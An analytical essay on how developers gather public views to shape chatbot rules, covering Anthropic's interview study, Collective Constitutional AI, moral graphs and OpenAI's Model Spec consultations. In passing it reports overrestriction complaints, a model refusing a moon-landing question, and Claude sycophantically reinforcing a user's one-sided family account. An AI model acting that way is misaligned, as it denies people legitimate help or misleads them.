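Anthropic reports that 67% of participants view AI positively, meaning that Claude rated their conversation 5 or higher on a seven-point scale. A chart in the same study shows an average negative sentiment rate of 33%. Since the two figures add up to 100%, the 33% apparently includes people rated at the neutral midpoint of 4.

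Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, object to the whole approach. They argue that interviewers and analysts should reflect on how their backgrounds shape their interpretations, and explain this to readers. Claude has no life history to reflect on, but this doesn't make it neutral, because it can reproduce the assumptions of its training data or of the company that built it. They also point out that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in this study.

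Publishing the instructions would answer part of the objection, and Anthropic could do that more easily than a human analyst could describe every influence on their judgement. The rest is harder to answer at this scale. A commenter on the article asked what researchers should do when a study needs thousands of interviews in many languages, which would be extremely difficult to do by hand. Cotter and colleagues accept that AI tools can support research. Their argument is strongest against treating the resulting counts as a substitute for understanding the people interviewed.

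### How people wanted a chatbot to behave

Only a few of the categories concern how a chatbot answers, mainly unreliability, overrestriction and sycophancy. Anthropic explains that the answers were about AI in general and that it removed the names of other companies' products from what it published, so even in these categories a quoted complaint could be about any chatbot unless it names Claude.

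About 9,400 people worried that AI was too restricted, and about 8,700 that it was too permissive or agreeable. These complaints are compatible, because a person could want a chatbot to answer frank questions about drugs and also to tell them when they are fooling themselves. The similar totals therefore don't necessarily mean that opinion is evenly split and that a developer should leave the model alone. One of Anthropic's examples of overrestriction is a participant who feared that AI would become "too optimized for avoiding discomfort". This person might welcome more disagreement from the chatbot as much as fewer refusals. It would help to know how many people raised both concerns.

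The sycophancy category also groups complaints that would call for different changes. Anthropic's description of it covers both AI that is too permissive and AI that encourages delusions. An American participant said that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of problems in their family and should have been more critical. Stricter rules about dangerous subjects would not have helped this person, who needed the model to question a one-sided account.

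Labels tend to drop the conditions people attach to their opinions, which are the most useful part for anyone writing rules. When the blogger in *anthropic research subject #80,508* brought up mental health, the interviewer asked what responsible AI would look like for people in a vulnerable state. The blogger replied that safety systems can be unnecessarily heavy-handed, but that users under 18 should always have protection. A classifier could label this as overrestriction, wellbeing or both, but none of these choices would preserve the proposal to treat adults and children differently.

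The question about behaviour came up there only because of what the blogger had just said, since the fixed questions were about AI in general. Anthropic can learn from the results that sycophancy bothers a substantial number of its users, but not how often the public thinks Claude should disagree.

### What people mention and what they believe

Measured concern about jobs depends heavily on the form of the question. In the interviews, 22.3% of participants raised jobs or the economy. In the Anthropic Public Record, the survey of Americans described earlier, 64% were worried about job loss. The populations differ, but this explains only part of the gap. The share was 24.6% among North Americans in the interviews, and still 54% among survey respondents who used AI at work every day.

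Survey respondents saw job loss on a list, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about it. An interviewee had to think of job loss without help and consider it worth typing. A list may prompt people to report worries they hardly ever think about, and an open question misses worries that don't come to mind. The survey is therefore better for estimating how many people share a concern, while the interviews are better for finding out which concerns people raise on their own, including any missing from the list.

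The distinction matters more when researchers use old interviews to answer new questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (April 2026) used Claude to infer participants' occupations, career stages and productivity gains from the December conversations. The interviewer had not asked about many of these directly, and Claude could infer a career stage for about half of the participants.

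Claude rated participants' productivity gains from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". A rating of 1 meant less productive and 2 meant no change, so five of the seven ratings were for improvements. If every participant had reported a gain and Claude had spread its ratings evenly from 3 to 7, the average would have been 5.0. About 3% of participants reported no gain or a loss and 42% gave no clear indication, which leaves about 55% who reported a gain. The study's scale for changes in speed used 4 for no change, which would have been better for productivity too.

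The study's main finding is that people worry more about losing their jobs if they work in occupations where people use Claude for a larger share of the tasks. For every 10-point increase in that share, the proportion who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points. Claude counted someone as threatened only if it found a passage indicating that their own role was at risk, which is a useful safeguard. But Claude inferred both the occupation and the worry from the same conversation. People who write at length about their work provide more evidence of both, and Claude might be more likely to read an ambiguous remark as a worry if it comes from a software engineer than from a teacher. Anthropic says that the inferences could be wrong and that the findings should be confirmed with structured surveys.

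In March, Anthropic announced a further study using the interviewer, on whether Claude improves people's lives over time, beginning with a small group of users. Anthropic's overview of the tool lists two published interview studies: the test with professionals and the one with 80,508 users.

### How labelling errors distort a count

Two figures describe how well a classifier recognises a view. Its sensitivity is the share of people who hold the view that it labels correctly. Its specificity is the share of people who don't hold the view that it correctly leaves unlabelled. Together they determine what the organisers will report:

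reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 5% of participants want a chatbot to refuse all medical questions, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of 10,000 participants, 500 hold the view, and the classifier finds 450 of them. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other 9,500, or 475 people. The reported share is therefore 9.25%, nearly twice the true share, and more than half of the people labelled as holding the view don't hold it. Interviewing more people wouldn't help, because the errors would grow in proportion.

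The same classifier distorts the reported share of a common view much less. If half of the participants held the view, the reported share would be 47.5%. The distortion is greater for rare views because far more people can be mislabelled as holding them than can be missed.

A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. In the example, the classifier classifies 94.75% of participants correctly, but a useless one that never applied the label would be correct for 95%.

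Anthropic reports an accuracy figure of this kind for a different classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge sentiment. Besides reviewing results by hand, the company tested it on 1,000 film reviews, and it classified 92.4% correctly as positive or negative. The classifier had labelled 11.6% of the reviews neutral, and Anthropic counted these as positive because the test allowed only two answers. The result shows that the model usually recognises praise, but film reviewers try to make their verdict clear, while people interviewed about AI may be describing something they both enjoy and fear.

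According to *Compacting*, the appendix describes the classifiers for the December interviews as "hand-validated". This is better than no check, but readers also need the sensitivity and specificity for each label. The published shares limit how low the specificity could be. Only 2% of participants received the label for geopolitics. If Claude had wrongly applied it to 5% of the people who never raised the subject, the share could hardly have been below 5%, so the specificity must be about 98% or better. The same reasoning rules out very little for sycophancy, because 10.8% of participants received that label. With the error rates in the invented example, the true share would be about 6.8%.

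### Correcting the count by hand

An organiser can correct the count without reading everything. In the example, people would read 500 randomly chosen conversations that received the label and 500 that didn't, without knowing which were which. On average, they would find that about 243 of the labelled participants really held the view, along with about 3 of the others. Applying these proportions to the two groups gives:

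corrected share = 0.0925 × 243/500 + 0.9075 × 3/500 ≈ 0.050

The margin of error is about ±0.7 percentage points. It would have been about ±1.4 points if the same readers had coded 1,000 randomly chosen conversations without the classifier. A classifier can therefore save a lot of work even if it is wrong about most of the people it labels, as long as someone measures its mistakes.

This method treats the human readers' judgement as correct, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a complaint counts as sycophancy, for example. Both should therefore code the same conversations separately and report how often they agreed. If they rarely agree, the category needs a better definition before anyone counts the complaints in it. Human readers are also useful in Anthropic's case because Claude conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and picked out quotations, so a misunderstanding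 that Claude is prone to could affect all three steps.

Classification errors can also create false differences between groups. Suppose 20% of people in two regions hold some concern, and the classifier has a specificity of 98% in both. If its sensitivity is 90% in one region's language and 70% in the other's, the reported shares are 19.6% and 15.6%. The organisers would see a four-point gap that looks cultural but comes from the classifier's uneven sensitivity.

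Anthropic reports that 18% of North Americans raised governance, compared with 12% of East Asians. Claude might miss the concern more often in Korean or Japanese, which would explain part of the gap. A general weakness in those languages can't explain all of it, however, since East Asians raised cognitive atrophy more often than people elsewhere. A hand-coded sample in each major language would show how much of the difference is real. Results for small regions need extra caution because they may come from few people. Anthropic's count of Central Asian participants rounds to zero thousand, so there were presumably fewer than 500, and the 17% of them who had no concerns would be fewer than 85 people.

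The length of people's answers could also affect the link Anthropic found between mentioning a benefit of AI and mentioning the matching harm. Suppose half of the participants write a lot and mention any given benefit 30% of the time and any given harm 30% of the time, while the other half write very little and mention each 5% of the time. Even if the benefit and the harm are unrelated, people will mention both about 1.5 times as often as expected by chance. That is close to the lowest of Anthropic's five figures, 1.6, but well short of the highest, 3.0 for emotional support and dependence. Comparing people who wrote similar amounts would show how much of the link is due to answer length.

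### Small groups in a large summary

Summaries can lose a rare view even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Anthropic's tool for analysing ordinary conversations with Claude drops any group of conversations below a minimum size. This protects privacy, because a description of a very small group could identify somebody. But in a consultation, the same rule would remove any view that only a few participants shared, however good their reasons were.

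Broad categories can also hide a view. In the December study, 5% of the people whose main hope was personal transformation wanted a romantic connection with AI. They were about 0.7% of all participants, but that is roughly 550 people, more than took part in the whole moral-graph trial. Anthropic mentions them briefly, but the chart doesn't show them. Their views would matter a great deal to anyone writing rules for how a chatbot should respond to a user who declares love for it.

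Quotations can have the opposite effect and make a small group look large. Only 6.1% of participants named emotional support as what AI had done for them, but Anthropic found their stories among the most affecting and quotes several at length. In one, a Ukrainian soldier describes AI friends pulling him back to life. Anthropic states the percentage alongside the quotations, which helps, but readers may still remember the soldier better than the number.

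*Compacting* raises a different concern, which is whether a company can understand people whose words it receives only as bullet points and selected quotes. For the World Bank's project in the late 1990s, researchers in 23 countries spent long days with poor people and often wrote up their notes until dawn. The team in Uzbekistan reported that sympathy for the people they met was its most important finding. Anthropic did its study with about 25 people in roughly three months. Its staff did read some of the interviews and describe being moved by them, but the quotations Claude selected may have given them a livelier picture than the typical conversation would.

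Someone who reads a random sample of the conversations in full can notice complaints for which the software has no category. Reading 300 conversations gives a 95% chance of finding a view held by 1% of participants, provided the participants who hold it mention it. At five minutes each, this takes only 25 hours.

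## Turning what people said into rules a model follows

Before a developer can make much use of the finding that 11.7% of participants complained of overrestriction, somebody has to turn the complaint into an instruction, an example or a test. The form they choose affects what the model learns.

The invented participant who asked about a blood test complained that the chatbot told them to see a doctor, when they were asking because they couldn't afford one. A remark like this could take at least five forms, shown here with invented wording.

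| Form | What the remark might become | What the model would do differently |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | "Choose the response that gives the most useful health information" | Explain test results more fully to everyone, unless a principle against medical advice outweighs this one |
| Values card for a context | When someone can't get professional help, attend to care they can afford and signs that waiting is dangerous | Mention free clinics and warning signs, once it recognises the context |
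| Decided case | For an uninsured man with slightly high cholesterol, a panel prefers a reply that explains the result and suggests changes to his diet | Treat similar users the same way, after judging how similar they are |
| Amendment | A new sentence in the developer's existing rule on health: answer the question before recommending a doctor | Answer first and refer second, as far as higher-ranking rules allow |
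| Test set | "The reply explains the result" and "The reply mentions low-cost care", each marked yes or no | Nothing, until the developer acts on a low score |

The principle leaves out the reason for the complaint, which was money. The card and the case include it, but a user's first message may contain only the test results. The model would have to ask whether the user can see a doctor before the card or the case could help.

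### Principles from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. Participants voted on statements through Pol.is rather than giving interviews, and could add their own statements after casting 30 votes.

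The 1,002 participants matched American adults on age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company couldn't match them on race. The team also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this screen had produced poor data. The team assumed the screen would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. The other 42% may have wanted different things from a chatbot.

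Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with requests that training on a constitution couldn't satisfy. One such request was that the AI should report illegal activity. Removing it made sense for a model that could only write replies, but a developer whose model can send e-mails would now want to know how many people agreed with it.

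To choose among the remaining statements, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. The cutoff was 0.723. A statement accepted by 85% of each group scores 0.7225 and is excluded, while one with 95% support in one group and 77% in the other scores 0.7315 and is included. Konya and colleagues' rule, which uses only the support from the group that likes a statement least, would rank the first statement higher.

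The team based the cutoff on Anthropic's existing constitution, which it counted as containing 95 separate ideas. It took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also contained 95 ideas, because it wanted the two documents to be similar enough for the same training method to work on both. This was sensible, but it meant that the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were kept. Researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

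About half of the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the settings and the random seed. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). When people talked to both models at once and chose the better reply, they found little difference in helpfulness. The largest gap was in how harmless the replies were, at 22 points on the Elo scale, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear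 which model was more harmless, because Huang and colleagues call the score harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in the table.

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that includes questions without enough information to answer them. The unbiased response to such a question is that nobody can tell, so a general preference for objectivity could have improved all nine scores. Bias fell comparatively more for disability, and the team suggests this is because the public constitution has a principle about disability.

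The public model's answers to opinion survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. People can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to stay out of politics, so being less representative isn't necessarily a failure.

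The models also differed on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists accept that it happened, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

This is still better evidence that public input can change a model than the other projects offer, because only the constitution varied between the two models. But the team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. If the public constitution had one principle favouring full health information and another favouring caution, the person with the blood test could get either kind of reply.

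### Two ways to train on a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues designed the moral graph partly to settle such conflicts by ranking the values that apply in each context. They proposed two ways to train a model on it.

One method is to rate replies against the winning value. The developer has a model write several replies to a question, identifies the context and looks up the highest-ranked card for it. Human annotators or another language model then rate how well each reply follows the card, and the developer trains the model towards the higher-rated ones. If the user who asked about a blood test began to panic, the context would change, and the raters would use a different card for the next reply. This takes more work than using a constitution, because somebody has to identify a context and find a card for every reply.

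The other way is to train a reward model on the order of the values. The developer generates one reply for each value that applies in a context, then pairs the replies so that the one written from the higher-ranked value counts as better. In the earlier example with four values, D scored 0.412, A scored 0.338, and B and C scored 0.125 each. That gives five pairs, with D beating A, B and C, and A beating B and C. A reward model usually learns from a pair by minimising:

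loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))]

Here r₁ is the reward model's score for the better reply and r₂ its score for the worse one. The loss is small when r₁ is well above r₂.

The formula uses only the order within each pair, so it treats D's narrow lead over A the same as D's large lead over B unless the developer gives some pairs more weight. The narrow lead may also depend on a few votes, since the trial collected at most 15 per arrow on average.

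Rating replies against the winning card ignores the lower-ranked values, but a rater can point to the item on the card that a reply follows or neglects. Training on the order uses more of the graph, but the reward model has to infer from the pairs what makes a reply better, as it does with ordinary human ratings. If the reply written from the wisest value was also the longest, the reward model might learn to score long replies higher.

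Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model in their 2024 paper and wrote that both methods needed more work. They were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph and hoped to learn soon whether users would prefer the model.

A good test could follow the experiment by Huang and colleagues. A developer could train one model on the cards from a set of interviews and another on ordinary principles written from the same interviews, with everything else equal. Raters who didn't know which model wrote which reply would then compare them. If they saw no difference, the extra work of building a graph would be hard to justify.

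### Cases and the gaps between them

The University of Washington's Case Law for AI asks what a chatbot should do in particular situations rather than ranking values. According to OpenAI, the team recorded the experts' views as dimensions and considerations across specific scenarios. In the violent guest case, one dimension was the user's state.

For the blood test, the dimensions might be how abnormal the result is, the user's age, their symptoms, what care they can afford and which country they live in. With only three possibilities for each, there are 3⁵, or 243, versions of the case. Having 15 people judge each one would take 3,645 judgements, and a sixth dimension would triple that. A model can easily write all the versions, but it can't supply the human judgements, so the developer would have to collect judgements on some versions and rely on the model to reason from those to the rest.

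The best cases to select are probably those close to where the answer changes. If people agree that the chatbot should explain a slightly high result and insist on urgent care for a dangerous one, the useful cases are the results in between.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that the method requires organisers to name the experts in advance. For the blood test they would presumably choose doctors, who know which results are urgent but may be less aware of what it is like to go without a doctor. Adding patients who have gone without one to the panel would fix this, but the organisers would still have to think of including them.

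OpenAI's Model Spec already combines rules with a few cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't cover every situation and needs something like case law to interpret it. The Spec therefore includes short examples of good and bad replies, mostly to difficult requests. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply helps with the plan, while the bad one makes the user justify the business ethically first. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and uses larger test sets to cover more situations.

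### Amending the Model Spec

In January 2024, at the end of its grant programme, OpenAI announced a team called Collective Alignment, which would build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape the company's models. The team would also run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had directly informed some changes to the Spec.

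OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) is the fullest account of such an exercise. The participants, again about 1,000, lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. For each of 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, they ranked four replies, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good reply. There were no interviews, so nobody asked a follow-up question if an explanation was unclear.

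OpenAI chose requests on which people might reasonably disagree and asked participants to rank possible replies. It then gave its Model Spec to a reasoning model, which ranked the same replies by how well they seemed to follow the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

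The 80% may overstate how closely the public agrees with the Spec. If the figure counts pairs of replies, even a random ranking would match people's preferences half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranker on human preference data, so the ranker might agree with people whatever the Spec said. The company could test this by having the same model rank the replies without the Spec. If agreement stayed close to 80%, the figure would mostly reflect the ranker itself rather than the Spec.

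OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response with many more participants.

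The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the participants had not considered. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, names the main decisions:

| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Allowing it | Clarified that the Spec allows it, whatever the topic |
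| Political content tailored to particular people | Allowing more of it | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allowing it | Postponed, pending more research and product development |

OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, where participants wanted what OpenAI already meant the Spec to say, from changes of principle. The accepted change in the table was a clarification. The other two would have allowed things OpenAI wasn't yet willing to allow. So, at least on these subjects, participants had more influence on the Spec's wording than on OpenAI's policy.

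The refusal on political targeting is defensible. Participants considered each request on its own, and a single persuasive message looks harmless compared with a million tailored to individual voters. But this was a limitation of the exercise, and OpenAI could have reduced it by explaining the risk to participants and asking them again. It also didn't show them the final proposals, and it concedes that it may have misinterpreted what they meant. The moral-graph interviews at least let participants correct their own cards.

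OpenAI is also less likely to accept a change to a rule the higher that rule is in the Spec's hierarchy. No user can override the hard rules at the top, such as those against helping to build weapons, but users can change the defaults lower down by asking. If recommending a doctor were a default, the person with the blood test could tell the chatbot to stop doing it. They would most need a public consultation to change a hard rule, which is the kind of change OpenAI is least likely to accept. Defaults still matter because many people never think of changing them.

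An accepted amendment doesn't change a model immediately. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and it acknowledges that training can lag behind the document or teach a model something that contradicts it. Anyone in the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI credits many of the changes since 2024 to public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations. A public record linking each amended sentence to the remarks behind it would let participants check whether the company had understood them.

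### Public input as a test

A developer can also use participants' answers to measure its models without changing the rules. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *CoVal*, using the criteria from the August exercise. For each request, participants had rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. After cleaning the data, the team had 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria. It also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated criteria per request, chosen so that one reply could meet all of them.

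The full version preserves disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the reply to include the Islamic context, while another criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version includes neither, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

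In the full version, each criterion that a reply meets adds this amount to its score:

contribution = average rating × n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of people who rated the criterion. The fourth root keeps widely rated criteria from dominating the score. But when a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it, so n is 1. A single rating of 10 then counts as much as an average rating of 5 from 16 people, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

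To check the scores, the team had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The combined figure is more relevant to a developer choosing one default for everyone, but the individual figure indicates how often that default would disappoint a particular person.

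All the GPT-5 models tested scored above 50%. The versions that reason before answering scored higher than the chat versions, and an internal version that more often complies with harmful requests scored lowest. A developer can see which criteria a model missed, which is more useful than knowing only that people preferred another reply.

The result still depends on how the grader interprets each criterion. In one example, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The four criteria tell the model to avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are morally as legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5's chat version got credit for both, although its reply left blanks for the family's own beliefs and took no position on the morality of same-sex relationships. A strict grader would have marked the reply down for taking no position, which is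 also why a parent with traditional religious beliefs might have preferred it.

Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score isn't always better. The test set therefore shows where a model differs from the participants, but OpenAI isn't obliged to change the model to match their views.

### How often to ask again

Many teams in OpenAI's grant programme found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, though OpenAI's summary gives no figures. If the finding is right, a developer could collect people's views, spend months training a model on them, and release it after many of those people had changed their minds.

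Some of the change may be due to chance. Suppose support for a rule is 52% among 500 people on Monday and 48% among another 500 on Tuesday. Even if public opinion hadn't changed, two random samples of that size would differ by at least four points about one time in five.

Asking the same people twice avoids this problem, but an organiser could easily mistake errors in their answers for changes of opinion. If everyone has a fixed opinion but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, through carelessness or misreading the question, then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, will give different answers on the two days.

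A third round of questions would help separate the two explanations, because careless answers should produce about as much switching after a month as after a day, while real changes of opinion should accumulate. If 18% of people switch after a day, 19% after a month and 30% after a year, an annual consultation would probably be enough. If 30% had already switched after a month, the developer would need to ask much more often, or accept that the question has no settled answer and let users choose.

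OpenAI suggests that a good process should capture values that are hard to change and also notice when views do change. The moral-graph interviews were meant to find the hard-to-change values by asking what lies behind a slogan. It is still an open question whether the values on people's cards are steadier than their slogans. To test this, the organisers could interview the same people a month later without showing them their old cards, then compare how many had changed their value with how many had changed their opening opinion.

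Public input can also go out of date because the models change. The replies that participants ranked for the August 2025 exercise predated OpenAI's new approach to sensitive requests, so some of the participants' complaints may have concerned behaviour the company was already replacing. New abilities also raise questions that nobody asked the participants. OpenAI's Spec now has rules for autonomous agents, which act on a user's behalf. The person with the blood test may still want a chatbot to consider the cost of a doctor, but a chatbot that can book an appointment at a free clinic also needs a rule about whether to ask first.

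## What participants gained and what say they had

The teams in OpenAI's programme mostly looked into whether participants enjoyed the sessions, learned from them and trusted the people who ran them, usually with survey questions at the end. All of this can be true of participants who have no influence on a chatbot. A survey can't measure that influence because it depends on what the developer does afterwards.

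### Enjoyment and learning

At the end of each Remesh session, Konya and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with three statements. On average, 87% agreed that the experience had been "enjoyable or meaningful", though this doesn't show whether they found it enjoyable, meaningful or both. About one in ten recruits didn't finish, but even if all of them had disagreed, the figure would still be about 78%.

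The organisers of Deliberation at Scale told Moats and Ganguly that the chatbots moderating their video calls could be clunky. They added that participants mostly seemed to enjoy the calls and said they had learned from them. In the moral-graph trial, about 70% of people said they had learned about other participants' values. These answers don't show what people learned. An organiser could find out by asking participants, before and after taking part, to write the best case for a view they reject. People who hold that view could then rate how well each version represents them.

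### Confidence in the public

Konya and colleagues asked recruits before and after some sessions whether the public has insights that would help guide how AI assistants answer difficult questions. Each of these sessions had 250 to 300 recruits, and the share answering yes rose every time. The team's three runs included six sessions of this kind. If the team asked the question in all six, chance alone would raise the share in every one about once in 64 attempts.

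The rise in the share therefore probably wasn't due to chance, but the discussion may not have caused it. People who have just spent a session giving their views may not want to conclude that such views are useless. Dropout could also raise the share. Suppose 250 people start and half say yes. If 25 of them leave, 20 of whom had said no, the share saying yes among those remaining is 53%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only people who answered both times would avoid this problem.

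According to OpenAI, Deliberation at Scale found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. OpenAI gives no figure for the change. The team's final test had 449 participants.

A control group would show how much of such a change was due to the session. Meta's October 2023 forum on how generative AI should engage with users had one. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), which ran the forum with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, compared the changes among participants with those in a group that didn't take part. For example, if agreement with a proposal rose by 10 percentage points among participants and 4 points in the control group, the estimated effect of the forum would be 6 points.

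### Trust in the process

The other two statements in the Remesh survey were about trust. On average, 75% of participants said they would trust the process to create a policy that reflected informed public consensus, and 79% believed the team would use their contributions appropriately. Trust in the process was 69% in the first type of session, 76% in the second and 82% in the third. Different people took part each time, so the increase does not show individuals becoming more trusting. One likely reason for it is that the first group had no policy to look at, while the third had a finished one with arguments for and against it.

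Neither statement covered whether OpenAI would follow the policy. Someone could trust Konya and colleagues to write down what the public wanted and still expect the company to ignore it.

The figures also leave some doubt about how far people trusted the AI. OpenAI reports that some participants in its programme were nervous about using AI to write policy and wanted to know when and how organisers used it. It also reports that the Remesh process kept the public's trust by combining AI with other steps, such as expert review of the clauses and a final vote. But just before the trust questions, participants in the second type of session read a message that described the experts' work without mentioning that GPT-4 had drafted the clauses. They may have learned this earlier in the session. If they hadn't, their answers are weak evidence of whether they would trust a policy drafted by AI. The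 team could have tested whether knowing about GPT-4 affected trust by telling only a random half of the participants about it and comparing the two halves' answers.

Not everyone is uneasy about AI in politics. The Collective Intelligence Project, a group that runs public consultations on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The organisers warn that the survey doesn't represent any country's population.

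Adding human steps doesn't guarantee that a process is fair. A final vote lets participants reject what the model wrote, but when facilitators choose the clauses, participants have to trust the facilitators as well as the model. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the legitimacy of their process.

### Six assumptions and a class of teachers

Moats and Ganguly wrote the fullest critique of the programme. They read OpenAI's call, the ten teams' reports and related publications, looking for unstated assumptions. They also held five interviews with people from four teams and exchanged e-mails with two more. This kind of reading can reveal what a programme left out, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of what should have been included. Most of the people they talked to were project leaders, so the critique contains little about how participants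 saw their own influence. OpenAI had not answered their questions by the time they wrote.

They identified six assumptions, most of which at least one team had departed from.

| Assumption | What Moats and Ganguly suggest | A team that departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation must scale | Attend to particular people's needs, which large projects can do too | Deliberation at Scale, with many small calls |
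| It concerns one general model | Build smaller models for particular uses | Ubuntu-AI |
| One procedure suits everyone | Adapt the procedure to the group and the subject | Inclusive.AI, which compared voting methods |
| It should produce principles | Collect problems, experiences or example answers | Case Law for AI Policy |
| People should reach consensus | Explore the variety of opinions | Recursive Public |
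| Participants should be representative | Involve communities with a stake in the result | Inclusive.AI and Ubuntu-AI |

Because of these exceptions, the list is a better criticism of OpenAI's call than of the ten teams. Moats and Ganguly make this point when discussing their method, since they often noticed an assumption only because one team had challenged it.

The assumptions matter because the form of a consultation can exclude an opinion before anyone expresses it. Moats and Ganguly give the example of British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, which required certain kinds of evidence and so sidelined activists who wanted to argue that nuclear power was a bad investment rather than unsafe. Similarly, a consultation on how ChatGPT should behave in schools has no obvious place for someone who thinks schools shouldn't use it.

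In their session with teachers in Kolkata, the researchers tried to start from a practical task instead. The teachers agreed on a request to ChatGPT, which wrote multiple-choice quizzes in maths, physics and English. The researchers were looking for cultural bias and asked whether a sentence about a fox was too Western. One teacher said it wasn't, because the teachers try to expose students to lots of scenarios. The moderator then asked if they would like a more local version anyway, which led to the sentence about the festival. Human moderators, like chatbots, can evidently steer a conversation towards what they expect to find.

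The teachers raised the worry that students would learn to predict the questions later, when the researchers asked what problems ChatGPT might cause in teaching. The researchers think this worry emerged because the teachers tried the tool and then discussed it openly. They can't tell from one session which of the two mattered, since the teachers might have thought of the problem without writing a quiz. To find out, an organiser could give the quiz task to half of a larger group of teachers and ask all of them the same open question. A chatbot interviewer could run this test with hundreds of teachers, and Moats and Ganguly agree that open-ended participation needn't be small.

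### Advice or market research?

OpenAI had announced that the results of its programme would not be binding. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation PopVox, who argued at a conference that participation isn't democratic unless it is binding. Without something at stake, she said, it is merely "market research".

Devine and colleagues noticed the same gap in their own project. The Taiwanese process they adapted usually ends with parliament making a decision. In the pilot, the team sent the results to OpenAI, returned them to the participants and published them, but nobody had to decide anything. They concluded that future deliberations would need a clear connection to outcomes that participants care about.

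Without that connection, broad agreement leaves a company with a lot of freedom. When Devine and colleagues asked people to set priorities for governing AI, 307 of 389 statements won at least 70% agreement. On the narrower question of whether AI should adapt to local cultures, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level among a group of young people, and 43 of 75 did in Taiwan. Different people wrote each set of statements, which may explain part of the difference. But a company that consults the public only about priorities can truthfully claim to agree with nearly everyone while still making all the contested decisions itself.

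The comparison with market research is partly unfair, because companies usually keep market research private, whereas OpenAI published the teams' reports and code. Outsiders can therefore compare what participants asked for with what the company later did. Advice can also have considerable influence on people who answer to the public, such as legislators, who may lose the next election if they ignore a consultation. But people who dislike OpenAI's response can only stop using its products.

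Binding votes would create a different problem, since a thousand members of a survey panel would make rules for millions of people who never chose them. A company could instead promise in advance to adopt proposals that meet certain conditions, or publicly explain why it rejected them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly treats democratic control as a matter of degree. It proposes milestones for organisations that want to make their decisions more democratic, and counts Meta's forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as initial steps.

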